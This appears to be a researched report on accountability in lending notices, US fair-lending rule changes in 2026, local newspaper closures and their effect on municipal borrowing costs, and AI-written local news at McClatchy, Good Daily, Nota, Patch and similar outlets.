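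A lender using a simple scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, can easily find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed and reporting the largest shortfalls. A neural network does not keep separate points, so the lender needs a second calculation to estimate which inputs mattered most, and different methods can give different answers. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a refusal whether or not the reasons in it produced the decision. The CFPB told lenders in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The circular only interprets the law, and the duty to give reasons does not depend on it.

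If Company A had applied to an American lender and received a notice, the notice might have cited late payment of past debts. The company could have disputed the record if it was wrong and applied again. If the record was right, the notice would not have shown how heavily late payment counted or how far the company had fallen short. It also would not have had to name anyone who would listen to news of the restructuring, and the act does not require a lender to reconsider. European courts have begun to require fuller explanations of credit scores.

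Business owners get weaker protection than consumers. A lender may give its reasons orally to a firm with revenue of $1 million or less. Larger firms, and any firm seeking the kind of trade credit Costello and colleagues studied, generally must ask in writing to receive reasons. The lender sends the notice, even when another company built the model.

### The 2026 change to fair-lending rules

A notice concerns one applicant, so it cannot show that a lender's standard excludes one group more than another. To address such disparities, American regulators long relied on disparate impact, under which a policy that applies equally to everyone can still be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. For example, a bank might decline small loans because they earn it too little. Howell and colleagues found that small pandemic loans went disproportionately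 to Black-owned firms, so such a bank could turn away Black owners more often without anybody intending it.

The CFPB no longer accepts this reading of the act. It proposed a change to Regulation B in November 2025 and issued the final rule on April 22, 2026 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). The rule, which took effect on July 21, removes disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts the special credit programs that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the act came into force. The bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

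None of the three changes concerns the adverse action notice, so applicants can still demand reasons. But they lose a federal regulator willing to question a standard that nobody designed to discriminate. This loss matters more when software makes the decision. If someone can prove an officer's prejudice, it is intentional discrimination, which remains illegal. A scoring model can produce very different results for Black and white applicants without using race, and it applies the same standard wherever the lender does business.

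Private borrowers may still try the argument in court. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether judges will agree with the bureau. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule destroys the bureau's own enforcement, which once included a campaign against mortgage redlining.

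Anyone who brings such a case over business loans will need data on who applied and who was refused. Congress required lenders to collect this data when it passed Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The CFPB wrote a rule for this in 2023, and lawsuits and delays followed. The bureau has now amended that rule too, and KPMG (2026) expects the amendments to change little about what lenders must do at present. Until lenders report the data, researchers will often have to guess a business owner's race from a name and an address, as Howell and colleagues did.

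## Newspapers that closed or were bought by chains

A resident who suspects a bank or a council of treating people unfairly can rarely find the records alone. Local newspapers used to do much of that work. Their reporters made people explain themselves by attending council meetings and asking to see contracts. Newspapers also contributed to accountability because readers could dispute their editors' decisions, such as whose misconduct went on the front page.

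A town can lose local control of its newspaper but keep local reporting, or the reverse. If a chain buys the paper and runs it from another state, reporters may still cover the council, but nobody in town chooses what goes on the front page. If a local owner can no longer afford reporters, readers can still complain to her, but the paper no longer covers the council.

Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism count American news outlets every year. The Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports that in 2026 they found 238 news deserts, or counties with no source of professional, locally based news, 26 more than the year before. About 5,400 newspapers remain, compared with nearly 9,000 in 2004, and fewer than 900 of them are dailies. The Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that another 170 closed between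 July 2025 and August 2026. Most papers that have closed in recent years were small, and some shut because a retiring owner could not find a buyer.

The count of news deserts leaves out places where a paper survives but can't cover much. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters to cover an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

### What a closure adds to a town's interest bill

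Towns and counties pay for schools, hospitals and roads by selling bonds, which are loans from investors repaid with interest. Investors ask for a higher rate when they see more risk, so interest rates are one way to measure how a newspaper's closure affects local government. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, found that borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a closure, or about $650,000 per bond issue.

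Suppose a town borrows $65 million for ten years to build a hospital, about the average size and length of a bond issue in the study. At 3.5 percent, it pays $2,275,000 in interest a year. If the rate is ten basis points higher, at 3.6 percent, it pays $2,340,000. The difference is $65,000 a year, or $650,000 over the ten years.

The $650,000 is at the upper end of the range. Rates rose by 10.6 basis points on revenue bonds, which governments repay from a project's income, such as hospital fees, and by 5.5 basis points across all bonds. The smaller rise would cost the same town about $358,000. With the larger rise, a village borrowing $5 million would pay about $5,000 more a year, far less than a reporter's salary.

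In a 2018 working paper, Gao and colleagues tracked 1,596 daily newspapers in 1,266 counties from 1996 to 2015, leaving out counties that never had a daily. They counted a closure when a county's number of dailies fell to two or fewer, which happened in 204 counties, and looked at bonds issued at least three years after a closure.

"Closure" is a loose word for what the study measured. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of its data, only 68 shut down or merged into another paper. Another 152 kept publishing, but on fewer than four days a week. Because the estimate combines towns that lost a paper with towns whose paper published less often, it may also apply to places where a chain cuts back without closing a paper.

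### Ruling out a declining local economy

Economic decline might both close a county's newspaper and raise its borrowing rates, so Gao and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of the closure from that of the decline. They paired each closure county with a neighboring county of similar population that had its own paper. A regional slump should raise rates in both, but rates rose in the closure counties and barely moved in their neighbors, a difference of 7.3 basis points. The researchers also found no significant rise in counties that had at least four papers before one closed, where plenty of reporters remained.

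Neighboring counties can still differ. A factory closing may hurt one county's newspaper and tax base without doing much harm next door. Gao and colleagues therefore used the arrival of Craigslist as an instrument, as Nguyen had used bank mergers. The classified advertising website spread from city to city in the 2000s and took advertising away from newspapers. The researchers looked at counties within 30 miles of a city that got a Craigslist site, leaving out the city itself because Craigslist chose prosperous places first. In those counties, a newspaper closure became 9.6 percentage points more likely, and bond rates rose by 4.2 basis points.

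They present that figure as in line with their main estimate, but the two measure different things. The 4.2 basis points are the effect of Craigslist arriving in the area, and most counties where it arrived did not lose a paper as a result. Dividing by the 9.6 percent chance of a closure gives an implied effect of about 44 basis points per closure, eight times the main estimate. One possible reason is that Craigslist also drained money from papers that stayed open. If those papers laid off reporters, the 44 basis points include the effect of those layoffs as well as the effect of closures. The test supports the claim that weaker newspapers raise borrowing costs, but it is a poor guide to how much one closure raises them.

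The Cincinnati Post closed in 2007, when a 30-year business agreement with its rival, the Enquirer, ran out, so a contract signed in 1977 partly set the date. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that voter turnout and campaign spending then fell in the areas that had relied on the Post most. Local bond rates also rose sharply relative to safe government debt, but that comparison spans the financial crisis.

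Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extends the finding to the whole country. The group, which argues for public subsidies for reporting, estimates that governments in news deserts pay an extra $1.1 billion a year, or $38 per household. Its definition of a desert is much broader than Medill's and includes about 2,000 counties, because it uses newspaper data that are about a decade old and mostly cover larger papers. It also assumes that each county borrows in proportion to its population. The total is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

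### What officials did when fewer reporters were watching

Gao and colleagues attribute the higher rates mainly to lost monitoring. With fewer reporters checking how officials spend money, governments waste more of it and become riskier to lend to. After a closure, county governments' share of all wages paid in the county was 1.3 percentage points higher, or about $1.4 million for the median county. Taxes were about $85 higher per resident. Governments were also more likely to sell bonds by negotiating privately with one bank, which usually costs more than competitive bidding.

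These comparisons are looser than the one with neighboring counties because they compare closure counties with all others in the same year. Some of the measures are also ambiguous. Closure counties had about four more government employees per 1,000 residents, but whether those employees are needed is partly a value judgment. Lost monitoring may not be the whole explanation either. Resale prices for local bonds became about 5 percent more scattered after a closure, a sign that investors knew less about what they were buying. Lenders may charge more for that uncertainty even if officials behave as before.

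The city of Bell, in Los Angeles County, shows what can happen when a local paper no longer monitors the government. Its community paper shut down in the late 1990s. Its city manager, hired in 1993 at $72,000 a year, was earning $787,637 by 2010, when the median household income was about $30,000. According to Rebuild Local News, the council had approved the raises at public meetings. Anyone could have attended, so the city was transparent, but Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability, and Bell had no regular forum to question what happened. After the Los Angeles Times obtained the salary contracts in 2010, prosecutors charged eight officials within months, and the manager later received a twelve-year prison sentence.

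Local newspapers are not always good watchdogs. Gao and colleagues mention research on a town where the local media played down pollution by DuPont, the area's largest employer. They expect newspapers to be freer to report critically on local governments, because those governments buy little advertising.

### Television stations under a new owner

A new owner can change the news without closing the newsroom. Television offers good evidence because researchers can compare a station that changed hands with competitors serving the same viewers. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, made this comparison for Sinclair Broadcast Group, which has 193 stations and sends "must-run" segments to all of them. In September 2017 Sinclair bought 14 more stations, ten of which had their own news programs.

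Martin and McCrain collected weekday news transcripts from 743 stations between June and December 2017 and used a statistical model to sort 7.4 million short segments by topic. They compared changes at the purchased stations with changes at other stations in the same markets over the same period. Relative to those other stations, the purchased stations increased national politics' share of airtime by about three percentage points, an increase equal to a quarter of the average station's coverage. They cut local politics by about 1.4 points, or roughly 25 seconds of a half-hour program that normally devotes under four minutes to it. Their coverage also moved to the right, by about as much as a typical station differs from the average.

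The purchased stations' audience fell slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, and stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their competitors. The purchased stations should have gained viewers if the change were driven by audiences losing interest in local politics, which owners often say has happened. Martin and McCrain think cost is a better explanation, because a national story made in one studio can run everywhere, while a school board story is useful in only one market. Sinclair's stations also aired more about President Trump's scandals, which suggests that saving money mattered alongside politics. The study covers ten newsrooms and only about four months after the sale, so it doesn't show whether local coverage shrank further.

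Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, asked whether such changes affect officials. They studied 323 stations from 2010 to 2017, when Sinclair grew from 33 stations to 117. To separate the loss of local news from the effect of Sinclair's conservative national programming, they compared towns within the same market. All of these towns received the national programming, but only those that had often appeared in the news before could lose much local coverage. Those towns became 2.2 percentage points less likely to feature in a crime story, a drop of almost a quarter. Their police departments' clearance rate for violent crime (the share of cases that end in an arrest or an identified offender) fell by 4.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, relative to other towns.

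Clearance rates for property crime did not fall the way those for violent crime did. Local news covers violent crime far more than theft, so this difference makes the link to coverage more convincing. The effect appeared within a year and then faded, perhaps because viewers learned to discount what they saw.

Mastrorocco and Ornaghi doubt that lost monitoring explains their result. Most of the missing stories were about crimes, and coverage of arrests changed little, so officers who failed to solve a case were no more likely than before to escape a critical report. Internet searches for "crime" and "police" declined, and the effect was concentrated in towns with more residents over 55, who watch the most local news and press local governments hardest on policing. They conclude that residents worried less about crime and put less pressure on the police. They list the paper as published in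 a journal in 2025, and a 2022 version reached the same main conclusion.

A lower clearance rate is not clearly worse for everyone. The rate counts arrests and charges, whether or not a court convicts, and some residents may prefer that police spend their time on something else. In these towns, a company in another state changed how hard residents pushed police to spend time clearing crimes, and no one in the towns decided on that change.

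### Newspapers under investment firms

Private equity firms, which use investors' money to buy companies they hope to sell at a profit, became major owners of American newspapers after 2000. *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (Ewens, Gupta and Howell, 2022) compared newspapers before and after a buyout with newspapers that had not been bought out. After buyouts, newspapers shifted coverage away from local government and employed fewer reporters and editors, and turnout in local elections declined. But the newspapers also gained digital readers and were more likely to survive.

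Medill counted 136 newspaper closures in 14 months for its 2025 report. Half of those papers belonged to owners with five or fewer papers, and only eight belonged to investment firms, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). These figures can't show which kind of owner was safer because they don't include how many papers each kind had to begin with. A town may still face a choice between a thinner paper and no paper. Ewens and colleagues' results suggest that an investment firm may keep a paper open partly by cutting the reporting that served as a check on the council.

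Large owners made severe layoffs again in late summer 2026, at dailies owned by Lee Enterprises, USA Today Co. and McClatchy. McClatchy also uses AI to produce local stories. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative outlet ProPublica, told the Local News Initiative that metro papers owned by financial firms are "headed out of business" because of the way those firms run them.

### Whom a reader can complain to

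All of these studies measure the paper or station as a check on officials, and they include little about the loss of editors who had to explain their own choices to readers. Paste's *The Most Sinister Development in American Media*, an opinion piece relaying a CNN report, describes one piece of evidence for this loss, a promotional script that Sinclair gave to its stations. The script invited viewers to write in if they found the coverage unfair, but according to the accompanying instructions, head office would read the comments and reply on the stations' behalf. The local news director, whose name a viewer might know, did not have to answer complaints and might never see them.

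The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, made it easier for station owners to leave town when it dropped a rule that required them to keep a main studio in or near the community they served. Martin and McCrain point out that this made it cheaper for Sinclair to expand. The rule had not made stations listen to viewers, but it had given viewers a local studio they could visit.

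People in news deserts, places without local news, are also less likely to have spoken with a journalist. Media Confidential (2026), a blog on the media business, reports a Medill survey in which 9 percent of them had spoken with a journalist or given an interview in the past five years, compared with 22 percent of people elsewhere. News deserts are mostly rural, and the survey cannot separate the effect of losing a paper from other differences between the two groups.

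Losing a local editor and losing watchdog reporting need different remedies. A state press association that sends a reporter to council meetings can restore scrutiny of officials without giving readers any say over what it publishes. A chain could give every paper a resident editor with real control over the front page, but without reporters that editor would have little to put there.

### Whether online outlets fill the gap

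Gao and colleagues tested whether the internet made up for lost newspapers. After a closure, borrowing costs rose by 6.6 basis points in states where more people were online and by 9.0 in states where fewer were, a difference that could easily be chance. But the share of people online is a poor measure of whether anyone online was reporting on the county budget. In the years the study covered, up to 2015, most online outlets passed on news that others had gathered.

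Rebuild Local News cites a 2024 study by Matherly and Greenwood, which found that federal corruption enforcement increased after a major daily closed and that digital-only outlets did not have the same deterrent effect. The group concedes that newer nonprofit newsrooms set up to investigate government may do better than their predecessors, in which case its $1.1 billion estimate would be too high.

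Medill counts some 300 new local outlets in the past five years, most of them digital. The 75 that opened in the past year are fewer than half the number of newspapers that closed in roughly the same period, and a new site may not open where a paper shut. Traffic to local newspapers' websites has also dropped by half, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

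Some new outlets give a town back both a reporter at council meetings and someone local for readers to argue with. Harvey, Illinois, a poor suburb of Chicago, went for decades without a dedicated paper. Between 2008 and 2010, its officials sold bonds to fund a hotel and diverted at least $1.7 million of the money to the city's running costs, until federal regulators went to court. In 2021, a resident who struggled to find basic facts about the city founded the Harvey World Herald, which provides both. By 2025, the city was $164 million in debt.

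## Local news written by AI: McClatchy, Good Daily and Nota

A company can use a language model to publish news under a town's name without anyone in the town writing it. The company may be a newspaper chain that rewrites its own reporters' stories, or it may have no reporters and rewrite stories from other outlets. In both cases, a reader who finds a mistake has to work out who could correct it.

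McClatchy owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, including the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee. In 2021 it introduced a bot that wrote up home sales in Miami, and it later published AI summaries of its reporters' work. In early 2026 it began giving its newsrooms a more ambitious tool that it calls a "content scaling agent."

### Turning one story into several

The tool runs on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how it works, based on screenshots and accounts of a staff meeting. A journalist enters links to one or more stories already published on a McClatchy site, then chooses up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool can produce a bulleted summary, a script for a short video, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. Company policy requires a person to review the text before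 publication.

On April 9 the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about the grocery chain Publix possibly retiring the scales its customers have used for decades to weigh themselves. Eight days later the paper published a 212-word bulleted version, with a link to the original and a note about the use of AI.

An AI rewrite can change whom a local story is for. Reporters at the News Tribune in Tacoma, Washington, discovered an AI rewrite of a colleague's light story about a golden retriever that rode in a motorcycle sidecar. As the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) explains, local readers of the original would have understood that the dog lived in Gig Harbor, while the new version suited a national audience. Nobody had told the reporters that AI rewrites were being tested. They also noticed AI-driven testing that moved items around the paper's homepage,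 and worried that it was burying their work. Choosing what leads the front page is a value judgment that readers could once take up with the editor. An editor can still answer for that choice, but only if the editor knows why a story moved.

### Names on the stories

A byline tells readers which reporter to ask about a story. At the March 17 staff meeting, Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, said the company also wanted reporters' names on the rewritten versions to show "authority" to Google, whose changing algorithms had cut publishers' traffic. Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, said reporters could withdraw their names only if their contracts allowed it. The company would still use those reporters' work, without credit. "We have every right to use their work," she said.

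In Sacramento, 31 of the 35 members of the Bee's union signed a letter on March 27 withholding their bylines from anything the tool produced, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. They feared readers would think they had written it. The paper's executive editor, Chris Fusco, met union leaders on April 1 and confirmed that the Bee would not add their names.

What readers learned about a story's origins therefore depended on the staff's contract. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union at the time, AI versions carried the original reporter's name after "reporting by." The Herald labeled its versions "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter. The Bee named an editor and disclosed the use of AI. Vetter argued that a story might need no AI label if a reporter had substantially reworked the draft, because the label played down the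 reporter's effort. That is a fair point about credit, but readers also lost information in other ways. From April 7, drafts of the Google explainers no longer came with an AI notice unless someone added one, and that month the company removed its public AI guidelines from the Herald's website.

Unions at the Herald, the Bee and the Kansas City Star filed grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken a union contract. Their contracts required advance notice of any "major technological change." *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that unions at the Idaho Statesman and four Washington papers also filed grievances. It adds that the Bee's newsroom learned of the tool only because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story. On May 26, journalists at the four Washington papers held a one-day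 strike over pay and AI rules (West, 2026: *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*).

These disputes made management answer to reporters for its decisions, and readers benefited where the result was a clearer label. Elsewhere, stories have carried the names of journalists who did not write them. In September 2026 a Cleveland.com reporter objected after her byline appeared, while she was on her honeymoon, on a story she had no part in, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In November the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn reported that at least three journalists had stories on their centraljersey.com author pages that they did not write, according to an extract published by Deck (2026) in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* A resident who complained to any of these journalists would reach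 someone who knew nothing about the story.

### The sentence the Sacramento Bee removed

In April 2026 the Bee used the tool to produce an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a California congressman who has since resigned. One sentence conflated the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version before publication, as company policy required, but missed the mistake. After someone noticed it, the paper removed the sentence but published no correction, apparently breaching McClatchy's policy.

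Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, gave a different account. He said the paper's journalists had confirmed the article was factual before it ran, and that it was later changed because an editor thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement. If so, the text was ambiguous rather than wrong. But it matters in such a story which woman said what, and neither account explains why readers of the first version should not be told about the change.

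A correction tells readers what was wrong, which makes it a small act of accountability in Bovens's sense, whereas deleting a line only repairs the text. Publishers can correct AI mistakes as readily as human ones. When a New York Times reporter used an AI tool that turned a summary of a Canadian politician's views into a quotation, the Times explained in a published note what had happened and said the reporter should have checked.

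Human reporters confuse sources too, and one bad sentence is little evidence of how often the tool causes errors. CJR mentions only smaller mistakes at the Bee, such as evening roundups with the wrong day of the week. The larger concern is that reporters were responsible for checking text they did not control. McClatchy's staff had been told that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts," yet reporters now had to compare its text with their notes to catch mistakes they would not have made themselves. Most of them had refused to put their names to its output.

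During contract talks in the Pacific Northwest, McClatchy declined to set a policy on correcting errors in AI-made work, CJR reported in January 2026. The company also crossed out a sentence in a draft contract that would have required human direction and editorial review for any content created by AI, and suggested limiting the requirement to content "substantially" created that way. Bryan Clark, an Idaho Statesman opinion writer who took part in the talks, told TheWrap that the company wanted as much flexibility as possible with a technology that was still developing.

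Management can change a company policy on its own, but not a union contract, and a union can take a broken contract to arbitration. Clark said of the Herald's AI policy that management "can change it anytime they like." The contract that the Washington and Idaho newsrooms ratified in July bars the company from replacing staff with AI, using AI to impersonate journalists, or disciplining members for a chatbot's mistakes, according to CJR's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. Protecting reporters from discipline for a chatbot's mistakes is fair to them, but someone else then has to answer to readers for those mistakes.

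### McClatchy's reasons and the September layoffs

McClatchy defends the tool first on financial grounds. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that management wrote in a September memo that consumer revenue had fallen 41 percent while spending on local news stayed flat. Paid digital subscriptions fell 17 percent in a year, and visitors to its sites fell 39 percent. Executives argue that new versions of a story reach people who would never have read the original, and that choosing an audience may help a journalist see an angle the first version missed. A negotiator for the company told the Bee's union that the tool spares journalists from writing alternate versions by hand and leaves them more time for original reporting.

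*How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, published by What's New in Publishing, reports that the tool produced four of the company's top five articles in April, which is some evidence that people read the results. A town might reasonably accept a few bulleted summaries if that traffic paid for a reporter at city hall, but the traffic can come from national readers. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Statesman's union, said that staff who asked how the company knew its AI tools were working could not get an answer.

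On September 10 McClatchy began laying off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications. The cuts fell on the reporting that makes officials explain themselves:

- In Tacoma, the company laid off the reporter who covered city hall and local schools.
- The Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter, and its Spanish-language sister paper, El Nuevo Herald, lost its entire writing staff.
- The Idaho Statesman kept nine people after losing 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors.
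- In Kentucky, the Lexington Herald-Leader lost 13 journalists, including its city government reporter. Two reporters remained to cover both city and state government, according to WKYU's *McClatchy guts Lexington Herald-Leader newsroom, among nationwide layoffs*.

Gao and colleagues' work on borrowing costs gives towns a reason to worry about losing such reporters even when the paper survives.

It is less clear how much AI contributed to the layoffs. Management told the Lexington staff that it was matching resources to subscribers' changing interests. An unnamed person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were about business performance in some areas, not AI. Yet when the Idaho union formally asked, the company said that the layoffs were not due to an inability to afford the wages. At a company meeting on November 6, the chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, described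 a plan to build AI into the company's daily work as a way to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat." *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026), which draws on audio of the meeting, reports that executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. They presented four new websites, on crime, coastal living, the outdoors and college sports.

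None of this shows that software took over the laid-off reporters' work. The content scaling agent could not have done so, because it reworks stories that a McClatchy site has already published. If nobody reports on the Tacoma city council, the tool has no council story to adapt.

### A newsletter editor with 355 towns

McClatchy's readers can still write to a newsroom in or near their town, but Good Daily never had local newsrooms. In January 2025, Andrew Deck, a reporter at Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, revealed that Good Daily's AI-generated newsletters went out in 355 American towns and cities. Its founder, Matthew Henderson, a software engineer in New York City, confirmed the number. His system gathered stories from local outlets, summarized them and linked to the originals.

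The newsletters looked local, but KUNC (2025), a Colorado public radio station that found editions in Fort Collins and Pueblo, reported that all of them carried the same seven testimonials from supposed readers. The Limestone Post, a magazine in Bloomington, Indiana, found that a "Randy K." had praised the newsletter in its own city, in Terre Haute and in Bloomington, Illinois. An ordinary story about safe streets appeared with more than 4,000 likes, although readers had no way to like anything in the newsletter. Some people received it without subscribing. Readers could vote for a local nonprofit to receive a tenth of the advertising profits, but Deck found winners that had never heard of the newsletter, and there was no money to give them yet.

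Henderson put his own name on the newsletters and answered Deck's questions, so residents could in principle know who was responsible. But each was one of hundreds of thousands of readers, and the postal address belonged to a mail-forwarding service. Someone who spotted a bad summary could follow the link and contact the outlet that had reported the story, but its editor could correct only the original. Nobody in town had any say over which stories came first.

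The Limestone Post criticized the newsletter but thought it did well at gathering local headlines. Bloomington has at least seven news outlets, and before the newsletter it had no single place to see all their headlines. Local journalists, however, noticed no increase in visitors to their sites.

6AM City, which publishes local newsletters, bought Good Daily in 2025 and made Henderson its vice president of engineering. The company said that Good Daily's towns would gradually come under its editorial and ethical standards, and that some subscribers had told it they had few other reliable sources of local information. Under its plan, a town gets a dedicated editorial team only after its newsletter has grown in audience and revenue. The smallest places, which have the fewest alternatives, will probably wait longest for a local editor.

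### Nota's county sites

Nota sells AI tools to newsrooms, and McClatchy was among its customers. In September 2025, Nota launched 11 websites, each covering one or two counties that it had identified as short of local news. A story cost less than $10 to produce. Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, wrote at the time that one bilingual editor would soon be able to oversee ten or more communities.

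The system collected public records, press releases and recordings of meetings, and ranked possible stories by how much interest it predicted they would attract. Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* (2026) describes how the arrangement failed in Virginia. Tom Lappas, publisher of the Henrico Citizen, complained that Nota had taken his paper's stories and photographs. The reporter named on Nota's stories appeared to be working from Guatemala and also covered counties in Indiana and Utah. Officials in both Virginia counties did not know the sites existed until Axios asked about them.

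Poynter (2026), a nonprofit journalism institute, then looked at the whole network and found more than 70 stories that reused the work of at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit. The reporter, Jorge Rodríguez, admitted running local papers' articles through Nota's tools and publishing the results under his own name. Some of the rewrites introduced errors. One story presented a Utah bill on unlicensed day care as newly passed, two years after the legislature had passed it. Other stories put quotation marks around words nobody had said, and one shortened the painter Georgia O'Keeffe's name to "Ga. O'Keeffe."

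Brandau blamed contractors for not following the company's standards, which required them to use only primary sources. Rodríguez said that there were no written rules, that no editor checked his work, and that he could not meet his quota by ordinary reporting. But another journalist who worked for Nota told Poynter that she had used only official websites and recordings of meetings, so the copying was not inevitable. Both men said the sites were an experiment that the public was not meant to see, but Nota had issued a press release listing all 11 web addresses, and each site had a tool to help residents find where to vote.

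Nota acted quickly once reporters started asking questions. Axios contacted the company on Friday, March 27, 2026, and some stories came down that weekend. On Monday Nota dismissed Rodríguez, and by Tuesday it had taken all 11 sites offline. Two days later Poynter reported Nota was scrapping the network. But a week after the first inquiry, Lappas said nobody from Nota had apologized or explained what happened, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026).

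Kennedy's *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota* reports that the Globe also dropped the company after Poynter's article. Journalists could hold Nota to account by publishing, clients by ending their contracts, and publishers by invoking copyright, especially over the more than 30 images that Poynter found copied. A resident of one of these counties who read that an old law was new had none of these means. Readers got no corrections when the sites went offline, although Brandau said each story had received only a handful of views, probably from Nota's own engineers.

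Lappas recognized the stories because his paper, the Henrico Citizen, had written them. Nota said it aimed to serve places without local outlets, but several of its counties already had them. In a news desert, the same system would have had fewer articles to copy, but fewer people would have been in a position to notice its errors.

### Copies that no local editor can correct

Similar sites have kept appearing. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes Prism News, which uses AI to rewrite local reporting in northern Michigan. Its subjects include a chicken farmer named Jonah Ezell. If a rewritten story about him is wrong, he can ask the original outlet to correct its own version, but the outlet can't correct the copy. He would have to persuade the company that runs the rewriting system, which may not know whether his account or the original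 is right, since nobody there visited the farm.

The British website London News North published a story about a school in Enfield, Connecticut, becoming apartments for older people as if the school were in Enfield, north London. The story appeared to come from a Connecticut newspaper. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, relayed the finding from Press Gazette in November. A local reporter would have known that there was no such school in the London borough, but a program that matches place names can repeat the mistake for every town with a namesake.

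The Enfield Dispatch, a genuine local paper, has complained about North London News, a site that added invented quotes, organizations and councillors to stories taken from real newspapers. According to Press Gazette, one article cited a journalist at a news outlet that does not exist. It also presented a real councillor, Rebecca Challice, as a member of the council in Barnet when she serves on one in neighboring Hertfordshire. A resident checking the story could not call the journalist, and the real council could deny the story but not change it. The main remedy was exposure by another publication, which works only for mistakes that publication happens to notice.

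### Places where nobody was reporting

For some towns, the realistic alternative to AI-written news is no news. The number of journalists in Maine fell from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years, and most council meetings there have no reporter present. Tom Cochran and David Mortlock, friends who had moved to a small Maine town, started Civic Sunlight to help people like themselves, who could not sit through hours of recorded meetings. A language model goes through the recordings and writes a free newsletter, with each summary linked to the relevant moment in the video. Ten months after launch, Civic Sunlight covered about 20 towns and had more than 1,000 subscribers, according to CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025).

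Those links make the newsletters easier to challenge than Good Daily's or Nota's, because any resident can watch the council and compare. The links do not prevent mistakes. A newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the city council had approved money for a sports field and a library activity center. The council had only discussed the field, and the center had received its funding years earlier. The Concord Monitor, the city's newspaper, pointed out both errors. Cochran put the system's accuracy at 90 to 95 percent and acknowledged that the remaining errors were a problem in a product for the public. At that rate, one or two of every 20 factual statements would be wrong.

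Cochran and Mortlock responded by working with the Midcoast Villager, a local news organization in Maine. Its reporters use summaries of meetings they could never attend, including those on the island of North Haven, to decide what to look into. This puts a journalist whom residents can reach between the software and the published story. But because the reporters rely partly on summaries to choose which meetings deserve attention, they may never learn of a dispute that the model leaves out.

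Patch, a profitable company that publishes local news websites, has taken AI newsletters much further. Its system starts producing a newsletter for a community as soon as one person there signs up, and by March 2026 it covered 14,000 communities and had nearly a million subscribers, according to CJR's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026). Patch ended an earlier, smaller version with human editors in 2023 because it was not viable. The AI newsletters combine links to news with events and posts from the neighborhood network Nextdoor. Warren St. John, the chief executive, calls them a utility and does not claim they are serious journalism.

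St. John said that several times a week, readers tell Patch that a newsletter has used news from "the wrong Springfield." Patch can fix such errors once they are reported, and one wrong link does limited harm. Readers have less influence over the choice of subjects. Patch tries to avoid divisive topics such as local politics because it believes people want the news with the broadest appeal, like a Greek food festival on Main Street. A resident who thinks a zoning dispute matters more can unsubscribe, but there is no local editor to persuade. The newsletters therefore add useful information but do not provide the scrutiny of officials that a town loses when it loses its reporters.

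Paul Allen, a co-founder of the genealogy site Ancestry.com, launched Daily News in October 2026. The company tries to supply an editor as well as AI-written articles. Anyone can apply to run a town's paper. AI writes articles from public meetings and documents, and the editor decides how much to leave to the software. As of December 3, the platform had 45 papers, 34 with a human editor and 11 with a notice that they have "no local editor yet," according to CJR's *Automating local news*. Editors pay at least $299 a month and share any further subscription revenue with the company.

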